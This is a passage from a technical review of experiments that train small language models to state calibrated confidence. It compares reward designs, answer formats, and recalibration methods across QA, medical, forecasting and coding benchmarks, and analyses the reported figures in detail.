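A probe trained on the model's internal activations had a slightly lower ECE on TriviaQA than the trained model, at 0.019, but also a lower AUROC, at 0.817. On the two new datasets, the probe's ECE was much higher than the trained model's, at 0.210 on MedQA and 0.482 on CommonsenseQA. Damani and colleagues' probe and classifiers also lost much of their calibration out of domain. In both studies, the confidence that the model had learned to write separated right from wrong answers to unfamiliar questions better than a separately trained predictor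 did.

After training, the Qwen models were still less well calibrated than Llama-3.1-8B. ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.277 to 0.026 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.362 to 0.130 for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 0.533 to 0.148 for Qwen2.5-3B. AUROC rose to about 0.9 in all three, so the Qwen models learned to give correct answers generally higher confidence than incorrect ones, even though their confidence levels still didn't closely match their accuracy.

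These figures cannot be compared directly with those for RLCR because the models, questions and response formats all differ. In the closest comparison, Damani and colleagues took their finished RLVR model and trained only its analysis and confidence, using the squared error instead of the logarithmic score. Accuracy on HotpotQA stayed at 62.0% and ECE fell to 0.08, but AUROC was only 0.53, and the Brier score of 0.24 was no better than that of a constant confidence. They suggest that a model already trained on correctness alone may be a poor starting point, or that learning to answer and learning to judge the answers reinforce each other. Bani-Harouni and colleagues' high AUROC on TriviaQA shows that training the confidence alone can work well, at least when the model answers from memory and has had no RLVR training on the task.

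### Forecasting open-ended events

Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on about 52,000 forecasting questions that language models had written from news articles. Each question asks for a name, a place or another short answer. With each question, they gave the model up to five passages from articles published at least a month before the question was settled.

They compared three rewards on 207 questions from July 2025. They used a version of the Brier score where higher is better and a model that always states zero confidence gets 0. The model rewarded for accuracy alone scored below 0. The Brier reward, which is the same as RLCR, improved calibration but raised accuracy less than the accuracy reward did, and the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time. Adding an extra point for a correct answer cut this to about 4% and raised accuracy further, with an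 equally good Brier score.

Under RLCR, a calibrated guess never has a lower average reward than "Unknown", so the 40% needs an explanation. Chandak and colleagues point to the low reward for guesses that are right but have low confidence. Slightly overstating confidence can also make an unlikely guess score worse than "Unknown", which scores zero. A guess with chance p of being right and stated confidence q has an average reward of p² − (q − p)², which is positive only if q is below 2p. If the chance is 5%, a stated confidence of 12% already makes the average negative. With the extra point, the average for the same guess stays positive up to a confidence of about 28%, so the model can keep guessing while its confidence is inaccurate.

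Chandak and colleagues trained their final model with the combined reward and added 2,000 yes-or-no questions. On 302 new questions about events from May to August 2025, the model had a better Brier score than the much larger GPT-OSS-120B. Training also improved its calibration on SimpleQA, MMLU-Pro and a difficult subset of GPQA, none of which involve forecasting.

The type of training question made a large difference. In a smaller experiment, training on 20,000 open-ended questions raised the Brier score on open-ended forecasts from −0.009 to 0.086, while training on 20,000 yes-or-no questions raised it only to 0.004. A model answering yes-or-no questions doesn't have to propose an answer of its own, and can be right half the time by guessing.

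Chandak and colleagues also checked whether the model's probabilities for related yes-or-no questions were consistent. The average violation fell by 15% in their detailed results, although the figure in the paper's main text is 44%. Probabilities for "A and B" became much more consistent with those for A and B separately. But violations grew by 46% in the simplest test, which checks whether the probabilities of an event and its negation sum to 1. As with the sampled answers on HotpotQA, better confidence in single answers made confidence only partly consistent across answers.

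### Stating doubt at the end or during reasoning

In all of these experiments, the model states its confidence after choosing an answer. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) compared this with a marker the model writes during its reasoning whenever it is unsure of a fact. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO in both cases.

For confidence at the end, Guo and colleagues used the RLCR reward. Over 2,500 questions from five factual datasets, accuracy rose from 35.4% to 38.0% and ECE fell from 0.408 to 0.119. The share of wrong answers with a confidence above 50% fell from 89.9% to 3.5%. The remaining calibration errors follow the same pattern as in Damani and colleagues' out-of-domain tests. The averages reported for right and wrong answers imply that the model's mean confidence was about 48% on TriviaQA, where it was right 68% of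 the time, and about 44% on 2WikiMultihopQA, where it was right 28% of the time.

A right answer earned 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer earned −2 without it and 0 with it. If an answer has probability p of being right, it earns 7p − 2 points on average without the marker and 3.5p with it, so using the marker earns more on average when p is below about 0.57. The marker therefore shows only whether the model's confidence is above or below one fixed threshold, whereas a number lets each user choose a threshold.

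Training made the marker much more common on wrong answers (from 46% to 82%), but also on right answers (from 3% to 36%). These percentages are calculated from the paper's averages. Accuracy rose from 17.7% to 28.5%. Some of this gain probably came from better formatting, because the share of responses with a proper final answer line rose from 59% to nearly 100%.

The marker's advantage is that it appears early enough for software to look up a missing fact before the model answers. Guo and colleagues tested both signals as triggers for a document search, after which the model answered again.

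| Method | Exact-match accuracy | Questions with a search |
|---|---|---|
| Never search | 25.9% | 0% |
| Always search | 28.4% | 100% |
| Confidence at the end | 41.6% | 48.1% |
| Marker during reasoning | 40.9% | 61.4% |

Confidence at the end did slightly better with fewer searches, so the earlier signal brought no overall benefit in this test. Guo and colleagues credit the gains over the other methods to better decisions about when to search, but training must also have improved the answers themselves, or at least their match with the reference text. On the Natural Questions dataset, the confidence-trained model scored 52.4% while searching for only 25% of the questions, and the baseline scored 29.2% without searches. Searches alone could produce that gain only if more than nine in ten of them turned a wrong answer into a right one, but searching for every question lowered the baseline's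 score to 25.4%.

*RL-ARC* (2026) extends RLCR by having the model state its confidence in both its reasoning and its final answer.

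## Training the same models in all three formats

Wang and colleagues trained separate copies of the same models in each of the three formats, using the same reward. After training, the format still affected calibration, but mainly on questions unlike those used in training. On HotpotQA, where the training and test questions were of the same kind, the models were almost equally well calibrated in all three formats.

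### Models, data and settings

The experiment used three small open-weight models. Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B had already been instruction-tuned, or trained to follow requests, while Qwen3-8B-Base had only been pretrained. Wang and colleagues trained one copy of each model per format with the RLCR reward on the most confident answer, and another copy with RLVR, the plain correctness reward. The RLVR copies gave no confidence, so they serve only as a baseline for accuracy.

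For open questions, all three models were trained on HotpotQA without its supporting passages. The in-domain test was 1,000 held-out HotpotQA questions, and the out-of-domain test was the 644 clinical cases from MedCaseReasoning. Qwen3-4B was also trained in the opposite direction, on MedCaseReasoning. For multiple-choice questions, the models were trained on medical questions and tested on MedQA, MedXpertQA and MMLU-Pro.

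The training algorithm and its settings were the same for every format, and only the prompt and the rules for a valid response differed. In each round, the model wrote eight responses to each of 512 questions, and GRPO then made four updates, each using 128 of those questions. In every format, a response with a formatting error received a reward of −1.

### Open questions

In the table below, cells with three figures give the single number, ranked candidates and distribution, in that order. All models trained on HotpotQA.

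| Test set and model | RLVR accuracy (%) | Accuracy (%) | AUROC | Brier | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Llama-3.2-3B | 38.0 | 36.8 / 37.0 / 39.7 | 0.779 / 0.773 / 0.784 | 0.196 / 0.187 / 0.186 | 0.125 / 0.063 / 0.068 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen3-4B | 35.5 | 34.5 / 36.2 / 35.8 | 0.838 / 0.827 / 0.851 | 0.156 / 0.160 / 0.147 | 0.054 / 0.045 / 0.029 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen3-8B-Base | 40.7 | 42.2 / 41.3 / 41.5 | 0.794 / 0.806 / 0.808 | 0.177 / 0.176 / 0.172 | 0.040 / 0.047 / 0.039 |
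| MedCaseReasoning, Llama-3.2-3B | 17.7 | 18.2 / 18.3 / 17.5 | 0.577 / 0.644 / 0.645 | 0.381 / 0.268 / 0.153 | 0.473 / 0.348 / 0.119 |
| MedCaseReasoning, Qwen3-4B | 32.4 | 32.2 / 31.2 / 31.8 | 0.646 / 0.677 / 0.644 | 0.421 / 0.265 / 0.230 | 0.454 / 0.260 / 0.156 |
| MedCaseReasoning, Qwen3-8B-Base | 27.6 | 26.4 / 23.9 / 24.5 | 0.642 / 0.627 / 0.642 | 0.364 / 0.228 / 0.189 | 0.423 / 0.226 / 0.116 |

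The distribution's Brier score was only 0.005 to 0.010 better than the single number's on HotpotQA, but 0.175 to 0.228 better on MedCaseReasoning. Averaging the two datasets obscures this difference. For Qwen3-4B, the average advantage of 0.100 is far from both the 0.009 on HotpotQA and the 0.191 on MedCaseReasoning.

The in-domain result fits the theory. A model receives the same reward for the same top answer and confidence in all three formats, so with enough training on one kind of question, the models should reach similar confidences. The reward does not specify what a model should do on other kinds of question.

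Qwen3-4B's average confidence suggests that, when the model gave a single number, most of what it had learned about lowering its confidence did not carry over to clinical cases. On HotpotQA, its average confidence fell from about 94% to at most 40%. On MedCaseReasoning, if the model was overconfident at every level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE, which comes to about 93% before training and 78% afterwards, although only 32% of its answers were right. When the model gave a distribution, its average confidence on the clinical cases was about 65% before training and 47% afterwards. The instruction to divide probability among several answers applies to every question, including unfamiliar ones.

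The distribution mostly prevented the severe overconfidence that remained with the other formats, but it did not make the models good at judging individual clinical cases. Its Brier scores on those cases were all slightly worse than the scores from always giving the model's accuracy as the confidence, which would have been 0.144 for Llama, 0.217 for Qwen3-4B and 0.185 for Qwen3-8B-Base.

### Training on clinical cases instead

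When Qwen3-4B was trained on MedCaseReasoning, calibration differed between the formats even in-domain. On held-out clinical cases, the Brier scores were 0.359 for the single number, 0.279 for ranked candidates and 0.227 for the distribution, with ECEs of 0.355, 0.257 and 0.104. Accuracy was similar, at 37.0%, 34.5% and 35.7% in the same order.

The single-number model had not reached the best policy for its reward. Its ECE of 0.355 means that miscalibration lowered its expected reward by at least 0.126 per question, a loss it could have avoided without changing any answers. Training on similar questions is therefore not always enough to make the formats equal.

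Wang and colleagues note that training on HotpotQA helped on clinical cases, but not the reverse. The scores show some transfer in both directions, though much less from clinical cases to HotpotQA. Training on clinical cases improved the single-number model's HotpotQA Brier score only from 0.632 to 0.558, and the distribution model's from 0.336 to 0.279. For ranked candidates, training on HotpotQA gave a slightly better score on clinical cases (0.265) than training on clinical cases did (0.279).

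### Multiple-choice questions

The next table gives results for the two Qwen models after training on medical multiple-choice questions, with the formats in the same order as before.

| Test set and model | RLVR accuracy (%) | Accuracy (%) | AUROC | Brier | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA, Qwen3-4B | 78.2 | 78.8 / 78.1 / 79.5 | 0.672 / 0.762 / 0.763 | 0.160 / 0.159 / 0.141 | 0.091 / 0.046 / 0.038 |
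| MedQA, Qwen3-8B-Base | 76.5 | 77.5 / 74.7 / 76.5 | 0.725 / 0.722 / 0.733 | 0.155 / 0.169 / 0.158 | 0.047 / 0.058 / 0.053 |
| MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-4B | 71.9 | 71.3 / 71.3 / 71.5 | 0.668 / 0.801 / 0.800 | 0.214 / 0.191 / 0.159 | 0.174 / 0.155 / 0.052 |
| MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-8B-Base | 64.6 | 65.0 / 63.9 / 63.9 | 0.746 / 0.750 / 0.757 | 0.225 / 0.199 / 0.187 | 0.174 / 0.084 / 0.018 |
| MedXpertQA, Qwen3-4B | 19.2 | 20.7 / 19.4 / 20.4 | 0.532 / 0.534 / 0.551 | 0.646 / 0.499 / 0.384 | 0.688 / 0.581 / 0.451 |
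| MedXpertQA, Qwen3-8B-Base | 17.0 | 16.2 / 16.0 / 17.1 | 0.544 / 0.528 / 0.551 | 0.508 / 0.353 / 0.312 | 0.607 / 0.458 / 0.386 |

The single number has the best Brier score on MedQA for both Qwen3-8B-Base and Llama. Its margin over the distribution is only 0.003 for Qwen3-8B-Base, and the distribution scored 0.235 for Llama. These exceptions to the distribution's lead are on MedQA, the easiest of the three tests, which is also close to the training questions.

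The gap between formats is largest on MedXpertQA, even though it covers the same field as MedQA. A model trained on questions it mostly gets right learns that high confidence is usually rewarded, and this greatly worsens its score on a test where it is right only a fifth of the time. Even the distribution-trained models scored worse on MedXpertQA than the 0.25 they would have got by stating 50% every time.

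Wang and colleagues also report Qwen3-4B's Brier score for each of MMLU-Pro's 14 subjects. They class health, biology, chemistry and psychology as in-domain, and the other ten as out-of-domain. After training, the distribution format scored better than the single-number format by an average of 0.039 on in-domain subjects and 0.066 on out-of-domain subjects. But this advantage varied more among the subjects within each group than between the two groups.

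| Subject | Group | Single number | Ranked candidates | Distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | in-domain | 0.111 | 0.114 | 0.117 |
| Health | in-domain | 0.260 | 0.230 | 0.190 |
| Mathematics | out-of-domain | 0.071 | 0.064 | 0.067 |
| Physics | out-of-domain | 0.124 | 0.118 | 0.110 |
| History | out-of-domain | 0.341 | 0.316 | 0.231 |
| Law | out-of-domain | 0.512 | 0.408 | 0.297 |

Although the model had trained on medicine, the format made almost no difference in mathematics. It made a large difference in law. On multiple-choice questions, how badly the single-number model did on a subject is a better predictor of the distribution's advantage than whether the subject was in-domain.

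### How much of the original gap training removed

The distribution format already had an advantage before training. The next table shows how much worse Qwen3-4B's Brier score was with a single number than with a distribution, before and after training.

| Training questions | Test set | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 0.296 | 0.009 |
| HotpotQA | MedCaseReasoning | 0.255 | 0.191 |
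| MedCaseReasoning | MedCaseReasoning | 0.255 | 0.132 |
| MedCaseReasoning | HotpotQA | 0.296 | 0.279 |
| Medical multiple-choice | MedQA | 0.065 | 0.019 |
| Medical multiple-choice | MMLU-Pro | 0.076 | 0.055 |
| Medical multiple-choice | MedXpertQA | 0.394 | 0.262 |

Training removed nearly all of the gap on HotpotQA when the model trained on HotpotQA, and most of it on MedQA. It removed a quarter of the gap or less in the two transfers between open datasets.

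For a developer, it may be more useful to compare training the single-number format with just changing the prompt. On MMLU-Pro, the untrained Qwen3-4B scored 0.174 with the distribution prompt, while the trained single-number model scored 0.214 (lower is better). The untrained distribution did better in all 14 subjects except chemistry. It also did better on MedXpertQA (0.395 against 0.646) and on clinical cases, whichever open dataset the single-number model had trained on. The trained single-number model did much better on HotpotQA after HotpotQA training (0.156 against 0.336) and slightly better on MedQA.

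Wang and colleagues also tracked scores during Qwen3-4B's training, on the MedQA test set and on 2,048 random MMLU-Pro questions. They report that the distribution format converged faster and more smoothly, and attribute this to its better starting point. They conclude that a model has difficulty learning the best way to reason about confidence through reinforcement learning alone, so the choice of training prompt matters. This conclusion is limited by the HotpotQA result, where the single-number model started 0.296 behind and still almost caught up.

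### Confidence levels and ranking

The format changed ECE more consistently than AUROC. The two tables of trained models and Qwen3-4B's training on clinical cases give 14 comparisons between the single number and the distribution. The distribution had the lower ECE in 13 of them, by more than 0.1 in nine of those. It had the higher AUROC in 12, but by less than 0.02 in seven of those.

The clinical cases show the difference most clearly. After HotpotQA training, the distribution cut Qwen3-4B's ECE from 0.454 to 0.156, while AUROC was 0.646 with the single number and 0.644 with the distribution. For Qwen3-8B-Base, ECE fell from 0.423 to 0.116 and AUROC was 0.642 in both formats. The distribution brought the models' confidence closer to their accuracy, but did not make it better at separating correct diagnoses from wrong ones. Spreading probability over several answers would produce this pattern.

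Qwen3-4B on MMLU-Pro is one exception. Training in the single-number format lowered its AUROC from 0.764 to 0.668, while training in the other two formats raised it to about 0.80. Since ranked candidates did as well as the distribution here, the benefit seems to come from considering a rival answer, not from making the probabilities sum to 1. The sum rule may explain why ECE was lower with the distribution (0.052) than with ranked candidates (0.155). Qwen3-8B-Base shows no comparable gain in AUROC.

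Small differences in AUROC deserve little weight, partly because models tend to repeat a few round numbers, so answers often tie in confidence. When a right and a wrong answer tie, the usual definition of AUROC gives half credit, but the formula that Wang and colleagues print gives none. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) shows that the way ties are handled can decide a comparison. One method fell from best to worst when only the interpolation between points changed, on a measure of accuracy as a system rejects its least confident answers.

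Wang and colleagues checked whether the reasoning differed between formats by having a small GPT-5 model rate responses from the three prompts. It scored them from 1 to 5 on the strength of the evidence, awareness of uncertainty, and whether the confidence followed from the reasoning. On 200 MMLU-Pro questions, responses averaged 3.78 with the distribution prompt, 3.08 with the single-number prompt and 2.86 with the ranked-candidates prompt. The order was the same on HotpotQA. But ranked candidates usually gave better-calibrated confidences than the single number despite their lower ratings, so the ratings cannot fully explain the differences in calibration.

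### The long-prompt control

The distribution prompt might help only because it makes the model reason more carefully about its confidence. To test this, Wang and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B with the longer single-number prompt from their prompting experiments, which has the model consider alternatives without giving them probabilities.

| Qwen3-4B trained on HotpotQA | HotpotQA Brier | MedCaseReasoning Brier | MedCaseReasoning ECE |
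|---|---|---|---|
| Single number, short prompt | 0.156 | 0.421 | 0.454 |
| Single number, long prompt | 0.168 | 0.319 | 0.339 |
| Ranked candidates | 0.160 | 0.265 | 0.260 |
| Distribution | 0.147 | 0.230 | 0.156 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the improvement comes from having to predict a distribution, not from more detailed instructions. The results from the trained models only partly support this. On clinical cases, using the long prompt for the single number cut the distribution's advantage from 0.191 to 0.089, so about half of the advantage depended on how the single-number prompt was written. The long prompt is also the fairer baseline, because it is closer to RLCR as Damani and colleagues tested it.

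### The rest of the distribution

The reward depends only on the top answer, so training could have left the other probabilities unchanged or made them worse. Wang and colleagues checked this by measuring Qwen3-4B's multi-class Brier score, which improved on all three multiple-choice tests. Subtracting the ordinary Brier score, which covers only the top answer, shows how much of the improvement came from the other answers.

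| Test set | Multi-class Brier before | After | Improvement from top answer | Improvement from other answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 0.387 | 0.347 | 0.032 | 0.008 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.452 | 0.435 | 0.015 | 0.002 |
| MedXpertQA | 1.190 | 1.124 | 0.011 | 0.055 |

On MedQA and MMLU-Pro, nearly all of the improvement came from the top answer, as expected from the reward. On MedXpertQA, most of it came from the other answers. Higher accuracy (20.4% instead of 17.2%) explains part of this, because when the top answer is right, the other answers no longer include the right one.

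The trained model's MedXpertQA score of 1.124 is still very poor. It is worse than the score from assigning equal probability to all n options, which is 1 − 1/n and therefore always below 1.

### Tied confidences and accuracy

A list of candidates does not always identify one answer. If a model gives both A and B a probability of 0.4, they tie for the highest probability, whereas a model writing a single answer has to choose between them.

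Ties reduce accuracy only if the model could have told which candidate was better. Suppose A has a 45% chance of being right and B has a 35% chance. If the model gives both a confidence of 0.4 and picks one at random, its expected reward is 0.16. If it chooses A with a confidence of 0.45, its expected reward is about 0.20. Training therefore rewards breaking the tie correctly, but only slightly.

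On clinical cases, Qwen3-8B-Base was less accurate with the distribution (24.5%) and ranked candidates (23.9%) than with the single number (26.4%) or under RLVR (27.6%). Ties may have contributed, but with 644 cases, a difference of two or three percentage points could also be due to chance. In the other comparisons in the two main tables, the distribution was at most 0.7 points less accurate than RLVR.

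### Mathematics

Wang and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B in all three formats on mathematics, where prompting for several answers had lowered its accuracy. They trained on 2,359 problems from the MATH dataset that the model had got wrong at least once in four attempts, and tested on the text-only problems in OlympiadBench.

| Format | Training | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
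| Single number | before | 0.734 | 0.741 | 0.240 | 0.239 |
| Single number | after | 0.737 | 0.776 | 0.225 | 0.229 |
| Ranked candidates | before | 0.684 | 0.774 | 0.271 | 0.281 |
| Ranked candidates | after | 0.729 | 0.786 | 0.196 | 0.201 |
| Distribution | before | 0.670 | 0.653 | 0.298 | 0.305 |
| Distribution | after | 0.740 | 0.775 | 0.201 | 0.205 |

Before training, asking for a distribution lowered accuracy by 6.4 percentage points. Training removed all of this loss and most of the loss from asking for ranked candidates. The untrained model evidently could do the mathematics but did it less well when it also had to produce alternatives. Because the reward includes correctness, training could teach the model to solve the problem properly in the new format.

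Calibration improved much less. In all three formats, ECE was still at least 0.20 with about 26% of the answers wrong, so the models remained close to fully confident. No model had a meaningfully better Brier score than the 0.19 to 0.20 it would have received by always stating a confidence equal to its accuracy. Ranked candidates had the best Brier score and AUROC after training, so the sum rule brought no advantage here.

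### Recalibration after training

If the format mainly changes the level of confidence, a simple correction after training might have the same effect. Platt scaling, a standard method, converts a stated confidence c to log-odds, ln(c/(1 − c)), multiplies this by a slope a, adds a constant b, and converts the result back to a probability. A developer chooses a and b to fit a set of answers already marked right or wrong. Temperature scaling, a simpler version, divides the log-odds by a number T and adds no constant.

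The constant in Platt scaling matters for severely overconfident models. Log-odds are positive when confidence is above 50%, and dividing them by a positive T keeps them positive, so temperature scaling cannot bring confidence below 50%. It therefore cannot turn a stated 90% into the 32% that would suit Qwen3-4B on clinical cases, but Platt scaling can. In *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026), temperature scaling reduced the ECE of Llama-3.2-3B's written confidence on PopQA, a set of factual questions, from 0.568 to 0.302, and Platt scaling reduced it to 0.008.

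Neither method improves ranking as long as the slope is positive, because the order of the confidences stays the same. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) found a positive slope in all 22 combinations of model and task that it tested. In an extreme example from *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the best T for an RLVR model on MedQA was about 48. This squeezed all possible confidences between 0.38 and 0.62 but did not help a user pick out the reliable answers.

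Recalibration could probably close most of the gap on clinical cases. In the worst case, a well-fitted Platt correction would replace every stated confidence with the model's accuracy. The single-number models trained on HotpotQA would then have Brier scores of 0.149 for Llama, 0.218 for Qwen3-4B and 0.194 for Qwen3-8B-Base, compared with 0.153, 0.230 and 0.189 for the uncorrected distribution models. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) found that Platt scaling often reduced calibration error from above 0.4 to below 0.03, but tended to push all confidences towards the dataset's average accuracy.

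On MMLU-Pro, recalibration could not bring Qwen3-4B's single number fully level with the distribution, because the difference in AUROC (0.668 against 0.800) would remain.

A correction also needs marked answers from the kind of question the model will face. One fitted on HotpotQA would hardly change the single-number Qwen3-4B, whose ECE there was already 0.054, so the model would remain just as overconfident on clinical cases. *MedBayes-Lite* (2025) also warns that these corrections can become less accurate when conditions differ from those they were fitted on. The distribution's main practical advantage is therefore on unfamiliar questions for which a developer has no marked answers.

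Wang and colleagues did not report recalibrated scores for any format. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) recalibrated every method it compared, including RLCR, with temperature scaling, but did not compare the three written formats.

### Model size, number of runs and the choice of k

The three models have between 3 and 8 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues suggest that larger models might explore better and learn good confidence reasoning from any prompt, but they lacked the computing power to test this. Without training, the distribution's advantage was smaller for the larger models, so its advantage after training may also shrink with size.

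They report one score for each combination of model, format and test, with no measure of how much it would vary if they repeated the training. Gao and colleagues instead trained each method three times and compared the methods question by question. The choice of test questions alone could give each HotpotQA Brier score a standard error of up to about 0.01, so Qwen3-4B's in-domain advantage of 0.009 could easily be chance. Its advantage of 0.191 on clinical cases is more than seven times the standard error of that difference. The large gap also appears in all three models, so an unlucky training run is unlikely to explain it.

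Between the earlier and later versions of the paper, the Brier score for the distribution-trained Qwen3-8B-Base changed from 0.165 to 0.158 on MedQA and from 0.322 to 0.312 on MedXpertQA, while the figures for the other formats stayed the same. A difference of about 0.01 between formats is therefore probably too small to show which one is better.

The ranked-candidates format, with k fixed at 2, differs from the distribution format in both the number of answers and the sum rule. Wang and colleagues varied k and removed the sum rule only in their prompting experiments, where raising k made little difference. Raising k could matter more in training, since a model that practises writing longer lists may learn to use them better. Separating the effects of list length and the sum rule would require training with larger values of k, both with and without the rule.

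## Training experiments with answer sets and ranked lists

Wang and colleagues rewarded only the most confident answer on each list. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* based the reward on every answer on the list. Models trained this way found more right answers than models trained to give a single answer, but their first answers were less accurate on one task and their confidences were worse on another.

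Puri and colleagues trained copies of Qwen3-8B to give either one answer or a set of three. For each format, they trained one copy with an RLVR reward, which counts right answers, and another with an RLCR reward, which also subtracts the squared confidence errors. They used GRPO with 32 responses per question and did not divide advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Li, Xu and colleagues, in *Entropy-Aware Reshaping of Reinforcement Signals for Multi-Answer Reasoning*, warn that normalising rewards within a group can let a few early successes suppress other valid answers.

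The three tasks differ in how many answers can be right. In DDXPlus, the model reads a patient's symptoms and medical history, and any diagnosis on a reference list of plausible ones counts as right. The HotpotQA questions have one right answer each, but one or both of the paragraphs needed to find it are missing. MBPP consists of short Python programming problems. Many programs can solve each problem, and unit tests check whether a program works.

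### Right answers, first answers and length

Puri and colleagues compared the formats by sampling each single-answer model three times and treating the three answers as a set. In each cell below, the first figure is for single-answer training and the second is for set training.

| Task and reward | Right answers per set | Top-1 accuracy | Tokens for three answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDXPlus, RLVR | 0.62 / 0.79 | 0.50 / 0.42 | 1,191 / 677 |
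| DDXPlus, RLCR | 0.65 / 0.77 | 0.55 / 0.43 | 1,378 / 510 |
| HotpotQA, RLVR | 0.17 / 0.27 | 0.19 / 0.19 | 1,466 / 544 |
| HotpotQA, RLCR | 0.22 / 0.27 | 0.17 / 0.19 | 1,782 / 622 |
| MBPP, RLVR | 0.98 / 1.35 | 0.29 / 0.49 | 512 / 235 |
| MBPP, RLCR | 0.89 / 1.38 | 0.27 / 0.48 | 518 / 251 |

Models trained to give sets found more right answers than single-answer models in every row, mainly because separate samples from a single-answer model often repeat each other. On DDXPlus, three samples from the single-answer RLCR model contained about 1.5 different diagnoses on average. When Puri and colleagues collected 30 answers per patient from each RLVR model, the single-answer model gave about four different diagnoses and the set model gave about eight.

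One of the gains may be overstated. On HotpotQA, the single-answer RLVR model averages 0.17 right answers per set but has a top-1 accuracy of 0.19. These figures can't both describe the same sets, because any set whose top answer is right contains at least one right answer.

The sets also used 35% to 57% as many tokens as three single-answer responses, since the model works through the question once instead of three times. Under RLCR, a set of three diagnoses took 510 tokens, compared with 459 for one single-answer response. Part of this reduction comes from the single-answer RLCR prompt, which includes an instruction to analyze uncertainty separately and so makes those responses longer.

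Two programs count as different on MBPP if their parsed code differs at all, so more variety by this measure doesn't always mean different ideas. For example, one task asks whether two numbers have the same number of digits. Two of the set model's three programs solve it the same way, by converting the numbers to text and comparing lengths.

### Asking a single-answer model for three answers

The next table compares the untrained model, the single-answer model and the set model when each is given the same prompt for three answers. The comparison tests whether a developer can train on single answers and ask for a set only when one is needed. The figures are the number of correct answers per set.

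| Task and reward | Untrained | Trained on single answers | Trained on sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDXPlus, RLVR | 0.31 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| DDXPlus, RLCR | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.77 |
| HotpotQA, RLVR | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| HotpotQA, RLCR | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| MBPP, RLVR | 0.91 | 0.95 | 1.35 |
| MBPP, RLCR | 0.97 | 0.92 | 1.38 |

Training on sets was better than training on single answers every time, so the reward largely determines which format a model becomes good at. On DDXPlus, single-answer training with RLVR brought three quarters of the improvement that set training did. With RLCR it brought less than a quarter, and on MBPP it brought almost none with either reward.

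The same test helps explain why top-1 accuracy fell on DDXPlus. The single-answer RLVR model was right 50% of the time when it gave one diagnosis. When it was asked for three, its first diagnosis was right 42% of the time, the same as the set model's. Writing several diagnoses therefore made the first one less accurate even without set training, and set training did not reverse the drop. Under RLCR, the single-answer model's accuracy fell from 55% to 32% when it was asked for three diagnoses. The set model's first diagnosis was right 43% of the time, which was better than 32% but still below 55%.

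The set reward gives the model little incentive to recover the rest of the lost accuracy, because it depends only slightly on which diagnosis has the highest confidence. In Wang and colleagues' mathematics experiment, asking for a distribution also lowered accuracy at first, but their reward depended on the top answer, and training eliminated this drop. The tasks differ, so this comparison is only suggestive.

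The set model is better for a physician who reads all three diagnoses. It gives 0.77 correct diagnoses per patient, compared with 0.65 from three samples of the single-answer model. The single-answer model would be better for software that acts only on the first diagnosis.

On MBPP, top-1 accuracy under RLCR was 0.27 with single-answer training and 0.48 with set training. But the single-answer baseline was weak, since the untrained model reached 0.34 to 0.37 just by being asked for three programs. Set training may have worked better because three attempts per response give the model more chances to earn a reward, though Puri and colleagues did not test this explanation.

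They also trained the RLVR version on DDXPlus with sets of two to five answers, and report that larger sets contained more correct diagnoses. The table in their appendix is hard to reconcile with this. It shows the number of correct answers per set falling from 0.78 to 0.68, 0.65 and 0.62 as the set size rises from two to five. If these figures are instead the share of answers that are correct, the number per set rises from 1.6 to 3.1. But sets of three would then contain about 2.0 correct answers, far more than the 0.79 in the main results.

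### Calibration on diagnosis and programming

Each cell in the next table gives the ECE and then the Brier score for the first answer. The RLVR models had no training in stating confidence and did so only because the test prompt asked them to.

| Task | RLVR, single | RLCR, single | RLVR, set | RLCR, set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDXPlus | 0.34 / 0.35 | 0.02 / 0.24 | 0.16 / 0.27 | 0.01 / 0.24 |
| HotpotQA | 0.48 / 0.38 | 0.13 / 0.16 | 0.38 / 0.30 | 0.31 / 0.22 |
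| MBPP | 0.56 / 0.55 | 0.53 / 0.53 | 0.54 / 0.51 | 0.37 / 0.38 |

On DDXPlus, RLCR almost eliminated calibration error in both formats, but neither model learned much about which patients were hard to diagnose. Both models had a Brier score of 0.24, slightly better than the score of about 0.25 that either would get by always stating its own average accuracy.

Fixed confidences would also have scored about as well across the whole set. The set model's first diagnosis was right 43% of the time, and the other two together added an average of 0.34 right diagnoses per patient. A model that always wrote confidences of 0.43, 0.17 and 0.17 would have an average squared error of about 0.18 across the three, the same as the trained model. The trained model's confidences distinguished the first diagnosis from the others, but apparently didn't show which patients' diagnoses were more likely to be right.

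In one of the paper's examples, a patient coughs up blood and has chest pain and a fever. The reference diagnoses include pneumonia and tuberculosis but not pulmonary embolism. The single-answer RLCR model diagnosed pulmonary embolism with a confidence of 0.75. The set model put the same wrong diagnosis first, at 0.45, followed by pneumonia at 0.35 and tuberculosis at 0.20. The set was more useful here, although a user who looked only at the first entry would still have seen the wrong diagnosis, with lower confidence.

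On MBPP, the set model had a lower ECE because its programs were more often correct. If both RLCR models were overconfident at every confidence level, average confidence was about 80% for the single-answer model and 85% for the set model. Accuracy rose more, by 21 percentage points, which narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy.

### The sum-to-1 habit on HotpotQA

The set format clearly hurt calibration only on HotpotQA. Under RLCR, ECE was 0.31 for the first answer in a set and 0.13 for a single answer, with similar accuracy. Puri and colleagues attribute this to the model's tendency, already present before training, to make the confidences in a set sum to 1.

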